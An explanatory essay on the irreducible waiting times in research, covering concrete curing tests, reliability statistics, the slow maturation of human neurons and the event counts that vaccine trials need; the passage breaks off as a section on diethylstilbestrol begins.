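# Irreducible clock time in biology, medicine and long-duration engineering tests

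## Waits that faster thinking does not shorten

Concrete gains strength for weeks after pouring, and builders usually judge a mix by the load it bears at 28 days, so testing a new recipe takes four weeks. In *Sustainable Concrete via Bayesian Optimization*, Ament, Witte and colleagues (2023) used a machine-learning program that proposed batches of recipes to search for mixes with lower carbon emissions. For each recipe, the team cast two-inch cubes of mortar (concrete without the gravel), kept them damp at room temperature and crushed three at each of 1, 3, 5 and 28 days. The 28-day strength, they wrote, "can by its definition not be accelerated". A better program might find a good recipe in fewer batches, but each batch would still need 28 days before its final strength test.

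The natural wait is the part of a research step's duration that comes from the process under study, rather than from thinking, staffing, paperwork or building. Such waits occur throughout biology, medicine and engineering. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty writes that the bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions and a human cell about once a day, while Alzheimer's disease develops over decades. Natural waits matter more as machines take over more of the thinking. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, and natural waits are an obvious reason to doubt this.

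The natural wait in an experiment is the time that would remain if every person, permit and instrument were ready on the first morning. Much laboratory delay would disappear. Malina, in *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*, complains that a biologist who sends work to a contract laboratory can spend days getting a price, and several emails finding out where the samples are. Cloning a piece of DNA, which means copying it and putting it into living cells, takes up to a week by McCarty's account, partly for handling and partly for growth. A single *E. coli* cell needs thirty doublings to become a billion, which takes ten hours at the best rate. A robot on the night shift could remove the hours in which a finished culture sits until a technician arrives, but not the ten hours of growth.

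The 28-day wait in the concrete test is mixed in another way. An engineering standard specifies the day, and it could have specified a different one. But the reactions between cement and water determine how much of its final strength a cube has by any given day, regardless of the standard.

Speeding up everything except the natural wait has a limited effect on the total time. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes and the whole trip to 72. That makes the trip 2.5 times as fast, and no vehicle could make it more than three times as fast. The piece also argues that a fast thinker would try to shorten the remaining wait by designing a quicker test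 or finding the answer in old data.

Running more experiments at once also does not shorten any one of them. *BOxCrete* (Baten, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026), which continued the concrete work, tested 123 mixes in six successive phases. Curing 123 mixes one after another, at 28 days each, would take more than nine years, while six phases need only 24 weeks. More moulds would allow more mixes in each phase, but if the fourth phase depends on the results of the third, it cannot start until the third has cured.

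### Four ways to shorten a wait

Researchers who cannot sit out a wait have four broad ways to shorten it.

- They can run more copies, as when a factory runs ten machines for 100 hours in place of one machine for 1,000.
- They can speed the process up, as when a laboratory heats a concrete cube to harden it overnight.
- They can measure earlier, as when a drug trial records blood pressure and does not wait for strokes.
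- They can study something else in place of the slow thing. This may be a stand-in system (a faster organism, tissue or sample), such as the salt-marsh bacterium *Vibrio natriegens*, which doubles every 9.4 minutes and could replace *E. coli* in growing DNA. Or it may be a computer model, a simulation or trained predictor that does some or all of the experiment's work.

Most shortcuts replace the outcome of interest with a quicker measure. Someone then has to validate that measure by checking its predictions against cases where people observed the slow outcome.

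Malhotra, Zoldners and Lapinas (1964), in *Accelerated Test for Determining the 28-Day Compressive Strength of Concrete*, cured concrete cylinders normally for 24 hours, boiled them for three and a half hours, and then crushed them. An accelerated test like this one uses harsher or faster conditions than real use, and the tester then converts the result to what it would be in real use. For parts that fail, the conversion is ideally a single multiplier, the acceleration factor, which is time to failure in real use divided by time to failure in the test.

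Heating concrete can help predict its 28-day strength within hours, but it does not bring the concrete to that strength. *Prediction of 28-day compressive strength of high-slag concrete* (Mohan, Ajmal and Drewniok, 2025) describes an older oven method that takes seven hours, five of them at 93 °C. A common rule of thumb estimates how far concrete has hardened by multiplying the hours of curing by the degrees above −11 °C. Five hours at 93 °C come to 520 degree-hours, against 19,488 for a cube that spends 28 days at 18 °C. By this measure the heated cube is far from its 28-day state, and a heated strength of 42 megapascals did correspond to more than 65 at 28 days. The method works because earlier tests on pairs of cubes established how heated strength relates to 28-day strength. The Colorado Department of Highways' *Accelerated Concrete Strength Study* found that three heating methods could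 all predict 28-day strength, but only with separate equations for each source of materials and each class of concrete.

Engineers can also check concrete's strength early without heating it. Mohan and colleagues cite a rule that a test cube made with ordinary Portland cement should reach 46% of its specified strength at three days and 70% at seven, so engineers can identify a weak batch in the first week. The rule does not apply to mixes in which slag from iron furnaces replaces much of the cement, because slag reacts more slowly and adds its strength late. A sound slag mix therefore looks weak at day three. Using slag is also one of the main ways to lower concrete's carbon emissions, so the rule fails on some of the mixes that engineers now want to test.

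A trial's endpoint is the outcome it sets out to measure. A clinical endpoint matters directly to the patient, such as a fracture, a stroke or death. A biomarker is a measurable sign of a biological state, such as bone density. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016), produced jointly by the US drug regulator and the National Institutes of Health, separates biomarkers from measures of how a person feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint is a biomarker that a trial uses in place of a slower clinical endpoint. For example, trials of hepatitis C drugs check whether the virus is still absent 12 weeks after treatment rather than waiting for liver disease, which progresses slowly.

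A surrogate endpoint can mislead even when the biology seems clear. After a heart attack, patients who have more than ten premature heartbeats an hour run a higher risk of sudden death. *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, 2016) recounts that the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials used three drugs that substantially reduced these premature beats but markedly increased mortality. A drug can act on the body by several routes, so a marker that predicts which patients will die may not predict what a drug will do. To validate a surrogate, the Working Group generally asks for a clear mechanism and, in most cases, several randomised trials in which the effect on the marker predicted the effect on the clinical endpoint. Those trials had to run long enough to measure the clinical endpoint, so a surrogate can usually shorten later trials only after earlier ones have taken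 the full time.

The same holds for computer models. The one that Baten and colleagues built can spare a later user the 28-day wait because it learned from cubes that had already hardened for that long. Its training data were 533 strength measurements on their 123 mixes. On concrete mixes held back from training, it accounted for 94% of the variation in strength across all ages from 1 to 28 days. That figure slightly overstates its accuracy, because any model that has learned that concrete hardens will get part of the difference between ages right. At 28 days alone, it accounted for 89% of the variation, with a typical error of about 5.7 megapascals. Baten and colleagues warn that the model may not work on ingredients unlike those in its training set.

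### When more copies can replace time

Running many copies at once keeps the real system and the real outcome, but whether it saves time depends on how the risk of failure changes with age. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an item or person that has not yet failed will fail. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that a product's hazard rate usually follows a bathtub-shaped curve. The rate falls over the first weeks or months as defective units drop out, stays roughly level for most of the product's life, and climbs at the end. The climb is due to wear-out, which is failure whose hazard rate rises with age because damage accumulates.

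On the level stretch, a working unit's age does not affect its chance of failing in the next hour, so an hour on one unit counts the same as an hour on another. If the mean life is θ, the chance that n units all survive for time t is e^(−nt/θ). A test that ends without a failure gives 95% confidence that θ is at least the value at which this chance is 5%. Solving e^(−nt/θ) = 0.05 gives θ = nt/ln 20, or about nt/3. Showing a mean life of 100,000 hours, more than eleven years, therefore takes about 300,000 unit-hours without a failure. A hundred units accumulate these in 3,000 hours, or about four months, and a thousand units in 300 hours, or less than two weeks.

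This exchange no longer holds when units wear out. Engineers often describe wear-out with the Weibull law, under which a unit survives to age t with probability e^(−(t/α)^b). The characteristic life, α, is the age by which about 63% of units have failed, and b is the shape. The hazard rate is proportional to t^(b−1), so it is constant when b = 1, rises in proportion to age when b = 2, and rises with the square of age when b = 3. NIST gives the example of car fuel pumps that run for 800 hours a year and have a shape of 1.5 and a characteristic life of 8,000 hours. About 30% of them fail within five years. Even with this mild wear-out, the risk of failure rises noticeably with age. A new pump has a 3% chance of failing in its first year, while a pump that starts its fifth year has nearly a 10% chance of failing during that year.

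The chance of no failures among n units in time t is now e^(−n(t/α)^b). Setting it to 5% as before gives n(t/α)^b = 3, and the characteristic life that a failure-free test shows is

α = t(n/3)^(1/b)

With n = 1,000 units, a test of length t can show a characteristic life of 333t when b = 1 (a constant hazard), but only 6.9t when b = 3. Showing a characteristic life of 100,000 hours therefore takes 300 hours of testing when b = 1 and about 14,400 hours, or some twenty months, when b = 3.

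| Shape b | Characteristic life shown by 1,000 units with no failures in time t | Units needed to show a life ten times the length of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 333t | 30 |
| 2 | 18t | 300 |
| 3 | 6.9t | 3,000 |
| 5 | 3.2t | 300,000 |

Three units have to run for the whole characteristic life, whatever the shape, and cutting the test to a tenth of that multiplies the number of units by 10^b, because young units are so unlikely to fail. When b = 3, a unit accumulates only a thousandth as much hazard in the first tenth of its characteristic life as it does over the whole of it. A thousand units tested for that long would produce one failure on average, and more than a third of such tests would produce none, so a test without failures proves little. As b grows, (n/3)^(1/b) shrinks towards 1. Units with a very large b all fail at nearly the same age, and testing many of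 them while they are young gives almost no information about that age.

All of this assumes that b is known, but b has to be estimated from failures. NIST notes that estimating both Weibull parameters requires at least two failures, that estimates from fewer than five are often very inaccurate, and that about ten exact failure times usually give reasonable ones. Testing more units does not make up for having too few failures, since five failures among ten units are more informative than two among a thousand. The failures also have to come from units that have aged, because early failures tend to come from defects unrelated to wear-out.

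Danzy and Smathers (1998), in *Reliability Assessment Test (RAT) Program Life Data Analysis Methods*, faced this problem at the US Naval Research Laboratory with atomic clocks for GPS satellites. The clocks had to have a mean life of 7.5 years, but the test was to run for only three, with few or no failures expected. In their example, three clocks run for three years, one for two and one for one, a total of twelve clock-years. Under a constant hazard, twelve clock-years without a failure are enough to show a mean life of 7.5 years with about 80% confidence. They thought that assuming a value for the Weibull shape parameter b would be difficult to justify, and planned to start with the constant-hazard method, though that too assumes a value, b = 1. A test without failures cannot distinguish this case from one in which the clocks wear out with b = 3. Each clock would then count by the cube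 of its running time, and the same test would show a characteristic life of only about 3.8 years.

Testers can also age the units faster. In what NIST calls true acceleration, harsher conditions (often heat, whose effect follows a known law) compress the time scale and change nothing else. The shape b is then the same at every stress level, so testers can estimate it from failures in the accelerated test. But each kind of failure has its own acceleration factor, and a test that is too harsh causes failures that would never happen in use. Accelerated testing therefore replaces uncertainty about b with uncertainty about how to convert test time into time in use, and that conversion also needs validation.

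Any attempt to shorten a natural wait therefore raises the questions of what sets the wait, what shortcut people tried, how much time it saved, and what they validated it against. In the oven test on ordinary concrete, cement chemistry sets the wait, heat shortens it from 28 days to a few hours, and testers compare the results with matching cubes left to cure in full. That comparison takes four weeks, but validating a shortcut for a thirty-year wait requires observations that began thirty years ago.

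## Growing human neurons in the laboratory

*E. coli* dividing at its fastest rate without pause would go through a thousand generations in two weeks. Baker's yeast, which doubles about every 90 minutes when well fed, would need two months, and human cells almost three years. Anyone who studies how cells accumulate mutations or evolve resistance to a drug has to wait for these generations to pass. Using more flasks improves the chance of catching a rare mutation but doesn't make later generations arrive sooner. Biologists therefore study many such questions in bacteria and yeast, and the results apply to human cells only where the mechanism is the same.

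Neurons involve a different kind of wait because they do not divide. Researchers grow them from pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into any cell type in the body and come either from embryos or from adult cells reset to an embryo-like state. Over a few weeks, the stem cells become neural progenitors, which still divide, and the progenitors give rise to neurons. But the new neurons resemble those of a fetus, and they need months more to extend their branches, form synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other) and fire reliably.

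Human neurons also mature slowly when transplanted into animal brains, which suggests that the culture dish is not the cause of the delay. *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation* (Ciceri, Baggiolini and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which human neurons placed in the cortex of a mouse took nine months to develop adult-like shapes and connections, while mouse neurons grown from stem cells took four weeks. *Combined small-molecule treatment accelerates maturation of human pluripotent stem cell-derived neurons* (Hergenreder, Minotti and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar comparison in rats with a form of Parkinson's disease. The rats recovered function four weeks after receiving mouse neurons, three months after pig neurons and five months after human ones. Since the hosts were alike, most of the difference must have come from the cells.

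The gap between species also widens as development goes on. According to Ciceri and colleagues, early embryonic development takes two to three times as long in humans as in mice, but neurons take about ten times as long to mature, so one mechanism may not explain both differences.

### What sets the pace

A progenitor moves to its next stage when one set of regulatory proteins disappears and another builds up. Both changes take longer in a cell that makes and destroys its proteins slowly. Nakanoh, Stamataki and colleagues (2026), in *Proteasome-dependent protein degradation shapes developmental tempo in mouse and human neural progenitors*, fed cells amino acids containing heavy isotopes and tracked how quickly the older, lighter protein disappeared. The median protein had a half-life of 18.2 hours in mouse progenitors and 27.9 hours in human ones. Mouse cells also produced protein a little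 more than twice as fast. In neurons that had stopped dividing, half-lives were still about 11 hours in mouse and 23 in human, so the difference does not seem to come only from mouse progenitors dividing faster and diluting their old protein sooner.

To test whether turnover causes the difference in pace, Nakanoh and colleagues manipulated the proteasome, the structure that breaks down most of a cell's unwanted protein. They inhibited it in mouse cells with a low dose of the cancer drug bortezomib, and over three days the genes typical of later stages became less active. The drug also harms cells, which could explain part of the slowdown. More persuasively, when the team made human cells produce more of a key proteasome component, more of the cells had become neurons by days 6 and 8, and fewer remained progenitors.

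It is harder to tell how much time this saved, because Nakanoh and colleagues compared the proportion of neurons on fixed days, which does not convert into days gained. A higher proportion could mean that every cell developed sooner or that more cells became neurons, and the team acknowledges that protein breakdown may affect which cells form as well as when. A narrower experiment gives some idea of scale, with a gain of hours in one step of a long sequence. Mouse progenitors normally take more than 18 hours to clear a protein called IRX3 and switch on the gene it represses. With a chemical that sends IRX3 to the proteasome, most of the protein had gone by 18 hours and more cells had switched the gene on.

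The segmentation clock is a simpler system for studying the same processes. It is a rhythm of gene activity in the embryo that times the formation of body segments, from which the vertebrae develop. *Metabolic activities are selective modulators for individual segmentation clock processes* (Matsuda, Lázaro and Ebisuya, 2025) gives its period as two to three hours in mice and rabbits, about four in cattle and rhinoceroses, five in humans and six in marmosets, which are small monkeys, so body size evidently does not determine it. The clock's core gene, *Hes7*, makes a protein that switches the gene off and then breaks down, allowing the gene to switch on again. The period therefore depends mainly on how long the protein and its RNA last and how long the cell takes to make more. The cell spends some of the production time processing introns, stretches of the gene's RNA copy that it cuts out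 before building the protein.

Protein breakdown and intron processing slow down roughly in proportion from species to species. The rest of production does too in mouse and human, the two species where researchers have measured it. This suggested that a common pacemaker might control them all. In fish, frogs and insects, temperature sets the pace, and a change of 10 °C alters the speed of most reactions two- to threefold. Mammals all have about the same body temperature, so many biologists looked to metabolism instead. Matsuda and colleagues tested this idea on mouse cells with two inhibitors: 2DG, which blocks the breakdown of sugar, and azide, which blocks the mitochondria's use of oxygen.

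| Treatment of mouse cells | Clock period | Half-life of Hes7 protein | Intron delay | Other production delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 152 min | 20 min | 9 min | 16 min |
| 2DG | 191 min | 32 min | no significant change | 21 min |
| Azide | 204 min | no significant change | 20 min | no significant change |

Each inhibitor slowed the clock by a similar amount, but through different steps. Combining the two stretched the period to 287 minutes, not far from the 325 minutes of human cells. However, long exposure to such combinations often killed the cells. The clock's period did not follow the cells' overall rate of energy production. Matsuda and colleagues conclude that evolution probably adjusted several separate controls together.

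Metabolism still matters. *Old enough to be a model?* (He and Smedler, 2026) reviews work by Iwata and colleagues in which human neurons given extra fatty acids, a fuel for their mitochondria, reached milestones several weeks early. This result matters more for shortening the wait than the clock experiments do, because almost any injury can slow a cell down, but speeding one up requires finding a step that was holding it back.

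Differences in protein turnover seem too small to explain the whole delay. They are 1.5- to twofold, which is close to the gap in developmental speed between early mouse and human embryos but well short of the tenfold gap in how fast neurons mature.

### Drugs that speed maturation

Ciceri and colleagues looked for another brake on maturation in the cell's epigenetic marks, the chemical tags on DNA and its packaging proteins that affect which genes a cell can use. Ordinary cultures mix new neurons with older ones, so to get neurons of the same age, the team grew human progenitors for 20 days and then used a drug to make them all become neurons at once. By day 25 nearly all had stopped dividing. The team followed them to day 100 and found that a group of genes that control these marks slowly became less active as the neurons matured. They also disabled 21 such genes one at a time. In 12 cases,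 this strengthened the cells' spontaneous calcium signals, a sign of electrical activity.

Most of these genes were already active in the progenitors, so the team tried treating the cells before any neurons had formed. From day 12 to day 20 they blocked EZH2, an enzyme that places a repressive mark on many genes needed for maturity, and then washed the drug out. At day 35, 15 days after treatment ended, the resulting neurons had levels of maturation-related gene activity similar to those of untreated neurons at day 50, 30 days after the same point. Electrically, treated neurons behaved like untreated ones at day 30 but fired more readily by day 50. Mouse neurons contained fewer RNA copies of the EZH2 gene and responded only mildly to the drug, as expected if this brake on maturation is weaker in mice.

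Hergenreder and colleagues, in the same laboratory at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, searched for drugs without assuming a mechanism. They screened 2,688 compounds on young human neurons, scoring the size and roundness of the nucleus, the length and branching of the neurons' extensions, and the response of two genes that switch on when a neuron is active. Because a drug could trigger those two genes directly without maturing the cell, the team treated the neurons for one week and measured them a week after removing the compound. The best candidates led to a combination of four drugs called GENtoniK. Two act on epigenetic marks, and two make calcium flow into the cell as it does during normal activity.

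Four weeks after plating, and one week after treatment ended, more than 90% of treated neurons fired when stimulated, compared with fewer than 40% of untreated ones. The electrical recordings covered only 11 cells in each group, but treated neurons also had denser synapses in several stem cell lines. GENtoniK had similar effects on spinal motor neurons and increased the pigment in pigment cells. The treated neurons were still not adult, because their resting voltage remained well short of the normal range, and they had reduced their use of a fetal component of one receptor without clearly increasing the adult component that should replace it. The experiment also did not establish how many weeks the treatment saved, because the team could not assign the treated neurons a precise age from the available reference data on gene activity in culture.

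Later work has supported the idea of an epigenetic brake but has not produced fully mature neurons. He and Smedler describe a genome-wide screen in which disabling either of two genes, for the proteins Menin and SUZ12, made human neurons mature faster. SUZ12 works in the same protein complex as EZH2, so a screen that did not target any particular gene supported the mechanism Ciceri and colleagues had found. *Suppression of ATM kinase signaling accelerates cellular senescence* (2026) reports a smaller screen of 111 compounds. The strongest hit blocked ATM, an enzyme that helps cells respond to DNA damage, and raised the signal from a synapse-related gene at day 17. As the title indicates, suppressing ATM also hastens senescence, a state in which damaged or ageing cells permanently stop dividing and change their behaviour, so a drug that seems to mature neurons may partly be making them senescent.

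### Forced conversion and long-lived organoids

A laboratory can also convert stem cells directly into neurons, skipping the usual progenitor stages. It does this by inserting a gene such as *NGN2*, whose protein switches on neuronal genes. According to He and Smedler, neurons made this way reach a given level of electrical function in about two to three weeks, compared with four to six weeks by standard methods.

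Much of that saving comes from producing neurons sooner. At 15 and 21 days, the converted cells most resemble early neurons of the fetal cortex. They form working synapses but generally lack NMDA receptors, which are important for learning, and dendritic spines, the small protrusions that carry many of the synapses in an adult brain. Another group, which inserted five genes instead of one, obtained spine-like structures only after about two and a half months. Converted human neurons also mature more slowly than chimpanzee and bonobo neurons made the same way, so forced conversion does not remove species differences in how fast neurons mature.

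Brain organoids, by contrast, are small balls of brain-like tissue that grow from stem cells, contain many cell types and develop in roughly the natural order. They develop slowly, and matching their age to that of a fetal brain is uncertain. Chiang, Tsai and Hou (2026), in *Opportunities and challenges in studying non-coding RNAs using neural organoid models*, list three comparisons based on gene activity and tissue structure. One matched organoids of about three months to a fetus of 11 weeks, another matched organoids of one to two months to a fetus of 12 to 13 weeks, and the third matched organoids of two and a half months to a fetus of 19 to 24 weeks. The oldest organoids were matched to the youngest fetus, so the methods of growing and comparing organoids evidently affect the match as much as their age does, at least in the first months. A larger comparison of 26 growing methods, which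 He and Smedler summarise, placed organoids younger than three months in the first trimester and older ones in the second.

Organoids take more than a year to approach a state like that after birth, and few studies run that long. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Brain Organoid Maturation*, found that most published work stops at 120 to 150 days. Organoids have no blood vessels, so once they are 3 to 4 millimetres across, too little oxygen reaches the middle and the cells there die. Rotating vessels, cultures with added blood-vessel cells and transplants into rodents have kept organoids alive for 200 to 300 days. These methods mostly allow researchers to wait out the full maturation time, though better oxygen and nutrition also help the cells mature. Huang and colleagues doubt that drugs alone can do much for organoids, because drugs do not supply the surroundings of a real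 brain. However, the drug combination GENtoniK increased synapses and spontaneous activity in organoids by day 60.

*Human brain organoids record the passage of time over multiple years* (Faravelli, Antón-Bolaños and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest such experiment. The organoids survived for more than five years, three times the previous record, according to Harvard Medical School's *Lab-grown brain ‘organoids’ set longevity record* (2026). The Transmitter's *Five year old human brain organoids aged on schedule* reports that gene activity and methylation, a chemical mark on DNA that changes with age, followed a human-like schedule. The organoids progressively lost neurons, but the team reduced the loss with a culture medium that kept the cells firing (ScienceAlert, 2026).

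Faravelli and colleagues also mixed young and old cells in the same organoid. According to a Japanese-language summary from Nature Asia (2026), older progenitors skipped early stages and produced, in two weeks, mature types of neuron that normally take two months. The older progenitors had apparently kept a record of their age and continued developing from that point. This could save time for a laboratory that already has a stock of old progenitors, but growing that stock takes time.

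### Whether a hurried neuron is the same neuron

No single measurement settles how mature a neuron is. Researchers look at its shape, its resting voltage and firing, its synapses, and how closely its gene activity matches that of donated brain tissue of known age. These measures need not advance together, and they did not in neurons treated with GENtoniK. In *Multifactorial approach is needed to unravel the maturation phases of human neurons*, Ben Mahmoud, Rátkai and colleagues (2025) argue for a common set of criteria, because current methods vary so much and researchers describe the resulting neurons so loosely. Without common criteria, a drug developer can choose the measure on which its drug does best.

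There is evidence that speeding up neurons' development changes more than its timing. The neurons that Ciceri and colleagues treated with the EZH2 inhibitor switched on some genes that untreated neurons had not switched on at either day 35 or day 50. In organoids, where several cell types form in sequence, the same drug slightly increased the proportion of early-born neurons, reduced the proportion of later ones, and made astrocytes (a kind of supporting cell) appear too soon. Hergenreder and colleagues raise the possibility that accelerated human neurons might take on properties of faster-maturing species, and leave the question to future single-cell studies.

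Shortcuts to mature neurons can hide the abnormalities that disease researchers want to study. *KAT6A-Mutant iPSC-Derived Cortical Neurons Display Precocious Maturation, Dysregulated Electrophysiology, and Altered Morphology* (2026) describes neurons grown from patients with a mutation in a gene that affects epigenetic marks. These neurons mature too early, and their shape and electrical behaviour are abnormal. If early maturation is part of a disorder, a drug that causes it in every culture could hide the difference between patients' cells and healthy ones. The same paper cites a finding by Schafer and colleagues that forced conversion erased the abnormalities in neurons from people with autism, apparently because the trouble begins in the progenitor stage, which conversion skips.

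Fetal neurons are the right ones for some questions. He and Smedler point out that groups of genes linked to autism and schizophrenia change their activity fastest between about 12 and 35 weeks after conception, so young cultures may capture how the risk begins even when symptoms appear decades later. Modelling Parkinson's disease, by contrast, will take cells that are aged as well as adult, according to Lorenz Studer, who led both Memorial Sloan Kettering studies. "No baby gets Parkinson's", he remarks in *MSK Researchers Hack Neurons’ Internal Clocks*. Researchers can imitate some signs of age by making neurons produce progerin, the faulty protein behind a childhood disease of rapid ageing. Progerin damages the cell's DNA and the envelope of its nucleus, but nobody has shown that it recreates the effects of sixty years of ageing on a neuron.

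To validate neurons that have been made to mature faster, researchers need to compare them with neurons that matured at the normal pace, either from donated brains or from cultures that have run for years, like Faravelli and colleagues'. Even a close match between single cells would not show whether they form normal circuits. In Bradford's *Human Neurons Play the Waiting Game*, the neurobiologist Pierre Vanderhaeghen says that researchers have not been able to test experimentally how the timing of development affects the resulting circuit. One hypothesis is that slow maturation helps to give the human brain its distinctive abilities. If so, circuits of accelerated neurons may lack some of the features that researchers use human cells to study.

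## Testing vaccines with more participants

Adding participants can shorten a vaccine trial, whereas adding flasks of neurons does not make the neurons mature faster. Much of the trial is spent waiting for enough participants to catch the disease, and a larger group reaches that number sooner. In 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech tested a COVID-19 vaccine this way in under four months.

The trial began on 27 July. By 14 November, researchers at 152 sites in six countries had randomly assigned 43,548 people aged 16 and over to receive two injections, 21 days apart, of either the vaccine or a salt-water placebo. Of these, 21,720 received the vaccine and 21,728 the placebo. The main endpoint was COVID-19 with symptoms and a positive laboratory test, starting at least seven days after the second dose, in people with no sign of earlier infection. The vaccine group had 8 such cases and the placebo group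 had 162. Both groups had been observed for almost the same time, so vaccinated people fell ill at about 5% of the placebo group's rate, an efficacy of 95%.

Those 170 cases came from about 35,000 people, each of whom contributed an average of 46 days to the count. With a tenth as many participants and the same infection rate, each would have had to contribute about 15 months. Adding participants can shorten the trial because, as with machine parts that have a constant hazard rate, a participant's chance of being exposed to the virus next week does not depend on how long they have been in the trial.

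The trial was also fast because the virus was spreading fast. The placebo group fell ill at a rate of 7.3% a year. In a trial of a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which causes lung infections mainly in winter, the placebo rate was about 0.6% a year, and 24,966 participants produced only 47 cases over a median of 6.7 months. Pfizer (2020) announced on 9 November that it had agreed with the FDA, the US drug regulator, to drop the COVID-19 trial's first analysis at 32 cases and wait for at least 62. The trial already had 94 cases by the time those discussions ended.

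### How many events a trial needs

A trial's statistical strength depends mainly on how many participants have the event that it counts, such as an infection or a death. For a trial with two equal arms, the number of events needed is approximately

d = 4(z1 + z2)^2 / (ln HR)^2

HR is the hazard ratio, the hazard rate in the treated arm divided by the hazard rate in the control arm, so a treatment that halves the risk has an HR of 0.5. The term z1 sets the false-alarm rate. It is 1.96 at the usual 5% significance level, which means that a treatment with no effect would appear to help or harm in 5% of trials. The term z2 sets the power, the chance that the trial detects a real effect of the expected size, and is 1.28 for 90% power. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* gives the general version, Schoenfeld's formula, which divides by p(1 − p), where p is the share of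 participants in one arm. With equal arms, p(1 − p) is a quarter, so dividing by it gives the factor of 4.

The formula follows from the uncertainty in the measured hazard ratio. If d events fall about evenly between the arms, the standard error of ln HR is about 2/√d. The true ln HR must lie z1 + z2 standard errors from zero to keep both false positives and false negatives rare. Setting |ln HR| equal to (z1 + z2) × 2/√d and solving for d gives the formula.

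At 90% power, a trial needs about 88 events to show that a treatment halves the risk, and about 844 to show that it cuts the risk by a fifth. (*An approach to trial design and analysis* lists 845 for the second case.) The number of participants and the length of the trial aren't in the formula, but they matter because together they determine how many events occur. N people with an event rate of r a year have about N × r events a year, so a trial that needs d events lasts roughly d/(N × r) years. If 10,000 people have events at 1% a year across both arms, there are 100 events a year. Showing that a treatment halves the risk then takes about ten and a half months, and showing that it cuts the risk by a fifth takes 8.4 years. In practice the second trial would take longer, because people drop out and those who have had a first event no longer add to the count.

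| Participants | Events per person per year | Time to show risk halved | Time to show risk cut by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 8.8 years | 84 years |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10.6 months | 8.4 years |
| 40,000 | 1% | 2.6 months | 2.1 years |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1 month | 10 months |
| 40,000 | 4% | 20 days | 6 months |

Quadrupling the number of participants shortens a trial as much as a fourfold rise in the infection rate. Effect size matters more. A treatment that cuts the risk by a tenth needs nearly 3,800 events, which would take 38 years in the 10,000-person trial. The prediction that better drugs will let trials finish in about a year relies partly on larger effects needing fewer events. Planners can also reduce the number of events needed by a quarter if they accept 80% power instead of 90%, but this doubles the chance of missing a real effect from 10% to 20%.

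According to Pfizer and BioNTech's briefing document for the FDA's advisers, their vaccine had to show an efficacy above 30%, a harder test than the formula's, which requires only an efficacy above zero. The companies planned interim analyses at 62, 92 and 120 cases and a final one at 164, which is about enough cases to pass the test if a vaccine prevents 60% of them. Their vaccine prevented about 95%, so the first analysis was enough to show that it passed.

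Planners have to guess the event rate in advance, and a wrong guess can add years to a study. *Phase angle as a prognostic nutritional marker for survival* describes a study of whether an electrical measure of body tissue could predict which patients with cancer of the upper throat would die. The researchers expected a hazard ratio of 2.5 and calculated that they needed 37 deaths for 80% power. They assumed that 15% of patients would die within five years, which called for 247 patients, and they enrolled 380 to be safe. Only 27 died, because the death rate was less than half of what they had assumed.

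### What more participants cannot shorten

COVID-19 cases counted towards the result only from 28 days after a participant's first injection, because the doses were 21 days apart and the second was allowed seven days to take effect. Those 28 days were about a quarter of the 110 days between the start of the trial and the November cut-off. Even a million participants would not have shortened them, because immunity takes time to develop in each person. The two groups' case counts began to diverge only about 12 days after the first dose.

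A later analysis found an efficacy of 91.7% from the eleventh day after the first dose until the second dose. The trial could not show how long protection from a single dose would last, because 99% of participants had their second dose as planned. To find out, researchers would have had to leave some people with one dose and follow them for months.

By early November, safety follow-up was delaying the application more than the number of cases was. The FDA wanted a median of two months of safety data after the second dose, which Pfizer did not expect to have until the third week of the month. Pfizer applied for emergency authorisation on 20 November (Fink, 2020, *Emergency Use Authorization Overview and Considerations for COVID-19 Vaccines*). The two-month period was chosen, like the 28 days of the concrete test, but regulators cannot change how long a side effect takes to appear.

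Adding participants makes a trial more likely to detect side effects that are rare but appear quickly. With about 19,000 vaccinated people followed for a median of two months, the trial had at least an 83% chance of including a case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000 in that time. Doubling the number of vaccinated people would have raised the chance to about 97%. The chance of detecting a side effect that first appears after two years would have been zero with either number.

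The decline in protection also took time to observe. By March 2021, measured efficacy was 96.2% from seven days to two months after the second dose, 90.1% between two and four months, and 83.7% after that (95% confidence interval 74.7% to 89.9%). More participants would have narrowed that interval, but they could not have shown the efficacy at six months in November 2020, because nobody in the trial had reached that point.

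The vaccine's success then made longer comparisons harder. Pfizer and BioNTech had planned to follow participants for two years, but from December 2020 they offered the vaccine to people in the placebo group as they became eligible for it. At the time of the March analysis, only 8% of the vaccine group had at least six months of blinded follow-up after their second dose. The FDA's advisers had discussed the loss of placebo-controlled follow-up in advance, and some stressed the need for long-term safety data because no licensed vaccine had used the technology before. Pfizer replied that the trial could lose 20% of that follow-up and keep adequate statistical power. This reply addressed the number of events, but comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people at two years also requires some people to remain unvaccinated that long.

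### Diethylstilbestrol and the daughters

The best-known case of delayed harm from a medicine involves diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen prescribed to prevent miscarriage and premature labour. According to *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*, doctors prescribed it from 1938 to 1971, and an estimated two to four million pregnant women took it or similar drugs. Its use peaked in the late 1940s and early 1950s, when about 5% of pregnant women in the United States received it.

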